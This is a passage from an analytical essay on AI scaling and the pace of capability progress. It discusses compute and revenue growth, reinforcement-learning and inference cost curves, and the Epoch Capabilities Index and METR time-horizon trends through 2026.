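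The proportionality depends heavily on the assumptions. Anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of AI researchers, would fit the two trends equally well. The researchers show that adding human labour leaves the result unchanged if hiring slows along with compute. They also assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and keep speeding it up on a fixed stock of chips, so the projected delays are irrelevant to anyone who expects one.

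More recent evidence also fits poorly with strict proportionality. The best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Yet Epoch still says training compute is growing at the same fivefold rate. The comparison is loose, since the index is not a time horizon and training is only part of research compute, but it suggests that a new method can change the pace of progress without a matching change in compute.

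The history of chips raises another objection. A 1990 forecast of Moore's law based on the industry's spending would probably have done badly, because up to about 2010 progress tracked time slightly better than cumulative investment, and tracked yearly spending least well. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, which seems to have roughly offset the growing difficulty of improving them. Engineers also had techniques in reserve that few forecasters would have counted on. In 1986, for example, a laboratory demonstrated an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which now prints the finest circuits.

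This objection is a good argument against reading exact dates off the model, but a much weaker reason to expect no slowdown. Chipmaking became more efficient as manufacturers gained production experience, whereas the time-horizon model describes how a system's ability responds to the compute put into it. People who make the objection also generally accept that a collapse in AI investment would break the trend, so a milder fall should presumably slow it.

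### Whether revenue can pay for the next multiple

The economic reply is that spending has no fixed ceiling if revenue from each generation of models is enough to pay for the next, especially if AI also enlarges the economy. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, makes the company's case in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to over $20 billion, so each roughly tripled every year. Friar adds that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

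These are unaudited company figures, and the revenue is a run rate, which scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is far more than it earned over the past year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its revenue for that year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

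Ord thinks it more likely that revenue drives compute. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, he suggested that OpenAI might also be setting prices so that revenue keeps up with investment, and he doubted that ten times the compute in any one year would have brought ten times the revenue. The match between compute and revenue is also looser than it appears, because gigawatts measure electricity and chips became more efficient over those two years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold. Tenfold revenue growth with 17-fold compute growth gives an exponent of 0.81, which is still far above the 0.05 for loss but no longer suspiciously close to 1. With only three yearly figures, the data are consistent with compute driving revenue or revenue driving compute.

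Anthropic's expansion shows that a company can finance compute before it has the revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors put up much of the money before revenue surged in 2026, but most of them wanted protection. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt, including a $24 billion portion that pays 5.75% interest. Lenders charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that had no such backing and would be repaid last. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

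Revenue has so far kept pace with compute spending. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, though they caution that the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026), which covers the company's filing for a stock-market listing, gives Anthropic's reported revenue as $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 146% in the second. If it kept growing 47% a quarter for a year, it would increase 4.6-fold, slightly faster than the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch finds in Anthropic's compute spending.

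There is little room for revenue to disappoint. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such commitments, and demand for its products may be nearing saturation. A chip shortage could also explain slower sales. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

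The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are under financial strain as well. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter of 2025 after operating costs and investment. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to a Financial Times count cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. They can borrow, but lenders will expect revenue to catch up with spending.

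Even complete success would only raise the limit on spending. If the two developers' combined revenue kept tripling every year from $105 billion, it would equal today's world output in a little over six years. You and Bye reach a similar figure for leading AI companies. They use it not as a forecast but to argue that within about six years, either this growth slows or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

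## Whether reinforcement learning and longer thinking follow better curves

Shortages of text and money make pre-training harder to scale, but since late 2024 many gains have come from reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning, two other uses of compute that the pre-training curve doesn't describe.

In reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems whose solutions software can check, such as mathematics questions with a known answer. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because the model writes its own training text, developers need suitable problems and checkers rather than more human writing. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly used a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, collecting 16 attempts each time a problem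 was used.

Longer reasoning happens when someone uses the model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each extra token uses more inference compute. Longer reasoning needs no new text either, although a model must first learn to do it well through reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's o1 chart

In September 2024, OpenAI published two graphs for o1, its first reasoning model. One plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for thinking. In both, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line against a logarithmic compute axis. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but each appears to span a hundredfold increase.

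*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the slopes. A hundred times more thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times the compute. He rounded up, since the training slope implies about 4,000 times. A later graph for o3, o1's successor, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,000 times. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more reinforcement learning raises accuracy about as much as three times more thinking.

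A straight line on such a chart doesn't show that a method is clever, because brute force produces one too, as Ord points out in his Forethought essay on these charts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports similar straight lines from running models up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau.

### Why reinforcement learning was cheap at first

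Each early GPT model used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Ord cites estimates that matching the gain from such a jump through longer thinking takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer thinking does, so he estimates that it would need a millionfold increase. He attributes this to how little a model learns from finding out whether a long answer was right. By his estimate, reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as predicting text.

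Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it started as a tiny part of the training budget. The table shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total budget.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
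| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought other leading developers were close behind and that one more tenfold increase might be the last cheap one.

The argument about rising costs is sound, but the millionfold figure depends heavily on the estimated slopes. If reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many tenfold increases in compute as longer thinking does, the figure would drop to about 30,000, and if the slopes were equal, it would be 1,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, notes that he read the slopes from a few points on unnumbered axes. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, and that the best method tested by Khatri and colleagues had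 more than twice the slope of a common alternative. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3.

### What a fitted ceiling means

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning scales. They fitted the S-curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out of training, R₀ is its starting value and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

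Their best recipe gave a model with 8 billion parameters a success-rate ceiling of about 61% and an exponent B of about 2. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as C^(−B), so halving it takes only 1.4 times the compute. Halving the excess loss in pre-training takes 91 times the compute with the original Chinchilla constants. Success rate and loss are different quantities, but reinforcement learning in this experiment followed a much steeper curve, which also leveled off much sooner.

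The curve is also far steeper than Ord's. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes about four times the compute, rather than thousands of times. The curve describes a small model approaching a ceiling of 61%, so it doesn't refute Ord's estimate, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always follow the slope in OpenAI's chart.

A fitted ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems with one method. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Using larger batches and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some of these improvements require little extra compute, but a larger model needs more pre-training, which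 is subject to the older scaling curve and its compute demands.

Short training runs are weak evidence of where the ceiling is. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. A straight-line chart like o1's therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling at slightly more compute than it shows.

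The ceiling may depend on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new strategies or only makes it choose some of its existing ones more often. Cheng and colleagues found evidence that training changes which strategies a model chooses. After training, the mathematics model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though the original model might have used it if given more attempts.

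They also gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem. On mathematics, the original model often solved more problems this way than the trained one, even though the trained one did better on a single attempt. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Their theory shows that both results can occur without the model learning any new strategy. If large models also learn no new strategies this way, further gains from reinforcement learning will depend on better pre-training or some other source of new strategies.

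### Costs that recur with every use

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), therefore asked how much of the recent improvement in AI depends on longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built from, measuring the gains in percentage points.

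| Test | Gain at equal answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model's answers. The split shows which gains make a model more expensive to run, but it understates what training contributed, because most of the gain in the third column also depended on reinforcement learning. The earlier model had not learned to make good use of such long reasoning.

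Long reasoning can be extremely expensive. In December 2024, o3 used about $3,000 of compute per task on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that an untrained person would solve for about $3 each. Ord (2025) later reported that the cost estimate for a cheaper setting of o3 had been raised tenfold, which presumably put the expensive setting at $30,000 per task.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that models use more compute partly because they take on larger jobs. If a model completes a ten-hour job instead of a one-hour job and uses ten times as many tokens, the total cost rises but the cost per hour of human work is unchanged. Redwood therefore proposes tracking cost as a fraction of what a person would charge. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on raising this fraction, but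 its graphs illustrate the idea with made-up data.

### Whether the burden lasts

Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks need long and expensive reasoning at first, but argues that the cost soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year.

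Developers do this partly by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and partly by teaching models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained by imitation can be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to do such work.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that between April 2024 and November 2025 the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the model with the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the total cost still rises tenfold.

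This answers only part of Ord's worry, because using the best models may cost more each year even though last year's level of ability will soon cost much less. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* likewise predicts that a shortage of compute will raise the price of the most capable models, even as smaller ones quickly catch up with today's best.

Gundlach and colleagues controlled for cost to estimate how much progress came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, this cut the measured rate of progress among the best-value models by about half. Costs explained much less of the progress on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a software test. The GPQA Diamond result also depends on which models are included, because controlling for cost made no difference among the seven that had set new records.

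A broader price index shows a much slower fall. Zhu (2026) estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* that list prices per token, adjusted for ability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. These adjusted prices did not fall between January and July 2026. The first version of the paper, from August, also reported a result for the price per completed task, but the revision withdraws it because the data can't show whether that price rose or fell. Each model's token use per task had been measured only once, in the summer of 2026.

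| What the estimate tracks | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | falls 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Cheapest way to reach a given performance since 2023 (Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, cited by Zhu) | falls about 13-fold |
| List price per token across the market, adjusted for ability (Zhu) | falls about 1.7-fold |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | unknown |
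| Cost of running the model with the best score (Gundlach and colleagues) | rises 3-fold to 18-fold |

The first two estimates track the lowest price available at each moment for a given level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The lowest price matters more for whether a given ability becomes affordable, because buyers can switch models. Zhu's separate per-task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest at some level of performance, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

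### Stacked S-curves

If every method eventually flattens, progress can stay steady only if new methods keep replacing old ones. Suppose each method adds h points to an ability score along an S-curve, and a new one reaches its midpoint every T years. The total is

S(t) = Σ h / (1 + e^(−(t − iT)/w))

where i numbers the methods and w sets how gradual each curve is. When the curves overlap enough, the total is almost a straight line with a slope of h/T.

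As an invented example, suppose h is 30 points, T is two years and w is 0.7 years, so that each method makes most of its contribution over about three years. The total then grows by 14.6 to 15.4 points a year, which hides the flattening of each method's contribution, but this steady growth depends on the timing of the methods.

| When the next method reaches its midpoint | Slowest pace in the gap |
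|---|---|
| On time | 14.6 points a year |
| One year late | 8.7 |
| Two years late | 4.7 |
| Never | falls towards zero |

In the last case, progress is still 13 points a year when the final method reaches its midpoint. The rate falls to 7 points a year one year later and to 2 the year after that. A long steady record is therefore weak evidence that another method will arrive in time, because the total would look much the same whether or not one was coming, until the last method reached its midpoint.

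Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it began as about 1% of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times before the cost mattered. A future method that also starts small could grow just as fast, whatever the cost of extending the older ones. But larger models can reach higher performance through reinforcement learning, so slower growth in pre-training could also reduce what the next method adds.

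People can divide almost any smooth trend into S-curves after the fact, so a useful test has to measure the parts separately. The S-curve idea would gain support if gains from an older method flattened while a new one raised scores at the same pre-training compute and cost per task, or if changes in method kept raising the ceilings of reinforcement learning. It would lose support if those ceilings stopped rising, if new methods added less or arrived less often, or if record scores came to require spending a growing fraction of what a person would charge for the same work.

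## What happened to the pace of progress between 2020 and 2026

The positions described so far lead to different predictions about these years. If strained inputs slow progress, the pace should have dropped as text and money became harder to multiply. If growing inputs offset diminishing returns, the pace should have held steady while effective compute grew by a steady factor. If small reductions in error let models complete much longer tasks, the length of those tasks should have grown fast even while test scores rose slowly. If progress comes from a series of methods, the pace should have changed when developers adopted a new one, even without a matching change in compute.

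### Compute by model generation

Until 2023, OpenAI's models followed a simple pattern. The 70-fold steps that Ord described in the Forethought essay took training compute from 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 to 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives similar figures for the later two but about half as much for GPT-2, which makes the first step roughly 160-fold. (OpenAI didn't report how many times GPT-2 read its training text, and other accounts range from 12 to 100.)

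The pattern broke after GPT-4. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with time horizons from METR's original set of tasks and scores on Epoch's capabilities index, explained below. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times GPT-4's, based on the most natural reading of Ord's remarks in the Tremlett and Ord thread.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the model above | 50% time horizon | Index score |
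|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | – | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 160 times | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 times | 5 minutes | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | 10 times | – | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | a third | 137 minutes | 150 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew 68-fold and the time horizon grew 36-fold. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute grew about threefold, yet the horizon grew 26-fold. GPT-5's compute is uncertain, but even the top of its estimated range (2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) is only about ten times GPT-4's. Under the original Chinchilla constants, tripling compute cuts the excess loss by 16%, so most of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 probably came from something other than a larger training run.

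GPT-4.5 was the best model of its kind but still looked like a modest gain. It scored 11 points more than GPT-4 but 5 points less than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. It was also only about 3 points ahead of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about an eighth of the compute assumed here for GPT-4.5. These results show that another tenfold increase in pre-training had become a poor way to improve a model compared with the alternatives. By Gwern's standard, they don't show that the scaling law failed, because OpenAI published no loss figures to compare with the forecast.

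### The reports of a wall

GPT-4.5 was known internally as Orion, and its disappointing tests had set off the debate in November 2024 about whether progress had hit a wall. TIME described the dispute that month, after Reuters and Bloomberg had reported diminishing returns at several leading companies. Gary Marcus said that the systems were not meeting the scaling laws' predictions and that "it seems like we are stuck". Sutskever said that gains from bigger models had plateaued. Altman replied that "there is no wall", and Anthropic said it had seen no deviations from the scaling laws. Most of them had a stake in the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe in scaling, and Sutskever had just founded a company with less compute than its rivals.

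Two researchers at Epoch AI gave TIME less dramatic explanations. Jaime Sevilla said that GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3, with about 100 times the compute, and had been out for only 19 months. Another hundredfold increase would need up to a million chips, more than any known cluster had. He also had the impression that people inside the companies had expected a model that could write a PhD thesis. Ege Erdil expected each tenfold increase in scale to require different innovations, but he didn't expect overall progress to slow.

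OpenAI released the full version of o1 a month later, and it beat the previous record on Epoch's index by 6 points. Models built on the same base give the clearest evidence that the new method caused such jumps. DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the base model behind V3. This raised training compute by 18%, by Epoch AI's estimates, and the index score rose from 133.1 to 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, and the one that reasons before answering scored 5.7 points higher than the one that doesn't. These gains are about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, though the reasoning models cost more to run.

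The reports were therefore right that pre-training alone was bringing expensive gains, but wrong if they meant that AI progress had stopped.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are poor measures of long-run progress because models soon reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-curve that relates a model's index score to its expected result on that benchmark. This lets it compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale has no maximum, like the Elo ratings of chess players. Epoch AI anchors it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

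Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two lines fitted better than one, but Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit equally well.

Progress before the break was slow largely because of one long pause. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. In the data behind the two-line fit, the record rose from 109 to 126 in the 15 months up to GPT-4's release, or about 13 points a year. It then rose by less than one point over the next 11 months, to February 2024, just before the fastest sustained rise so far. Progress before 2024 therefore seems to have come in bursts, though the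 early scores are very uncertain.

Epoch AI links the faster pace to reasoning models, although the dates don't quite match. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and the 90% interval for the break ends in August. The fit uses only 17 record scores, so it could easily misplace the break by a few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several kinds of curve on data that hadn't been used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

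Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6, but these rates cover partly different periods. Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the trend for other models ends in February 2025.

The newest scores show no slowdown. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, close to the 165 that the 14-point trend implied for its release date. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November, according to its *Our latest work*, so later scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists GPT-5.2 at 155 and the current best model at 173 on the revised scale, a gain of 18 points in about a year. The revision seems to have stretched the scale, since Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, now lists GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126. If the stretch is even, 173 corresponds to roughly 168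 on the old scale, almost exactly on the trend.

### METR's time horizons

METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR suggested that the seven-month doubling time might have shortened since 2024. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, used a larger set of tasks and reported faster growth.

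| Period | Set of tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original | about 7 months |
| 2023 to January 2026 | enlarged | 131 days |
| 2024 to January 2026 | enlarged | 89 days |

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. On the original set, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137, which implies a doubling every 6.2 months between their releases. On the enlarged set used in the January update, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling every 4.9 months. The starting date matters too, because a trend measured from 2024 begins at the end of the pause after GPT-4.

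In March 2026, METR lowered its recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12. This barely affects the trend, since a 20% cut at the end of two years of growth would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

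A more serious problem is that METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 tasks in the enlarged set take people eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The last model it had added by August 2026 was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May. The series is therefore of little use for detecting a slowdown in the second half of 2026.

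METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It adds that the lower part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The steady exponential growth up to early 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling, but nobody can yet tell where it would be.

### One kind of progress on two scales

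The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, but they may describe the same progress. METR's curve for a model with horizon H on a task of length t has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln H − ln t)))

where b sets the steepness. Epoch's curves have the same S-shape, with the model's index score in place of ln H and the difficulty of the benchmark in place of ln t. An index score therefore behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon. If each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of points, then a steady number of points per year means a steady doubling time.

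GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 index points apart, and their horizons on METR's original tasks are 4.7 doublings apart, so one doubling corresponds to about 5 points. At 8.3 points a year, the horizon would double every 7.3 months, and at 14 points a year, every 4.4 months. These are close to METR's first measurement of seven months and more recent estimates of four months. The conversion is rough for individual models. It predicts a horizon of 9 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR measured 19.

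The record therefore does not separately support the claim that task length has grown faster than test scores. Task length looks faster because its scale is not logarithmic. Both measures sped up around the same time, the index by about 85% and METR's original series by about 40%.

Percentage scores can mislead in the opposite direction, as FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, illustrates. The best score when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 was about 5%. On a corrected set, GPT-5.2 reached 32% in December. ProPakistani reports Epoch's figure of 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The best score is now 100%. Between December and June the record rose by about 9 points a month, and between June and September by less than 4, which looks like a slowdown. But the share of unsolved problems fell about sixfold in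 each period, and the later period was half as long. (The corrected set has only 43 problems, so the last 2% is a single problem.)

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Compute, spending on inference and the use of reinforcement learning all grew over these years, while algorithms and data quality improved. Suppose that every year compute grows fivefold, algorithms improve threefold and the index rises by 14 points. Any division of the 14 points between compute and algorithms fits the record equally well, because the two always change together. A longer record of the same kind wouldn't show how much each contributed.

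*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to separate them and estimates that better software gave a sixfold gain each year. If physical compute grew fivefold a year, software accounted for slightly more than half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. But "software" includes better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as better pre-training algorithms. The study also found that the average yearly gain in frontier capability was as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which took OpenAI just over five months.

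Researchers can't repeat the exercise for the newest closed models because it requires knowing how much compute was used to train them. Epoch AI could say only that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was very likely trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and there are no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

The supply of inference compute was also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some gains may therefore come from models doing more work on each problem, but that can't explain all of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Time is only a loose guide to compute, though, because faster chips also shorten it.

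A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an AI agent has to discover, and every leading model scored below 1% at its launch in March 2026. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. The 37-point difference required no further training. The rise from below 1% doesn't look like the result of brute force, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once leading models understood a game, they generally needed about as many actions as people do.

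Of the four predictions, the one about new methods has the best support, because the paired DeepSeek and Qwen models differ in method but are alike in many other ways. The prediction that progress stays steady while inputs grow fits the years since 2024, but it fits the speed-up only if effective compute also began to grow faster. The prediction that strained inputs slow progress has barely been tested, because total training compute apparently kept growing about fivefold a year even though pre-training became harder to scale.

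### How forecasts have fared

Claims of a general stall in AI progress have held up poorly. Marcus had warned since 2022 that one could come, and when he said in November 2024 that the field was stuck, the highest score on Epoch's index was about 137. By September 2026 it was 166, a larger rise than from GPT-4 to GPT-5. His narrower claim that bigger models alone would disappoint has held up better, since AI companies relied heavily on a different method.

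Many experts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a forecaster can underestimate benchmark results and still be right about AI's practical effects. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

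Ord had given a reason to expect such a gap in the Tremlett and Ord thread, where he wrote that reinforcement learning mostly improves abilities that developers can check automatically and care enough about to train. Benchmarks have therefore become less representative of other abilities since reasoning models arrived. If he is right, the index overstates how much general ability has grown since 2024.

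The slight slowdown that Ord expected in 2026 has not shown up in the index so far, and his main prediction, appreciable slowing from 2027, is untested. He suggested in the same thread that the future might look like a mixture of 2025 and the years from 2022 to 2024. An even mixture of the index's two rates, 14 and 6 points a year, would be 10 points a year. After a year at that pace, the record would be 4 points below the present trend, about as far below it as the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for the start of 2027. That slowdown might therefore not be clear until 2028. A fall to a quarter of the present rate would be clear by the end of 2027, when the record would be more than 10 points below the trend.
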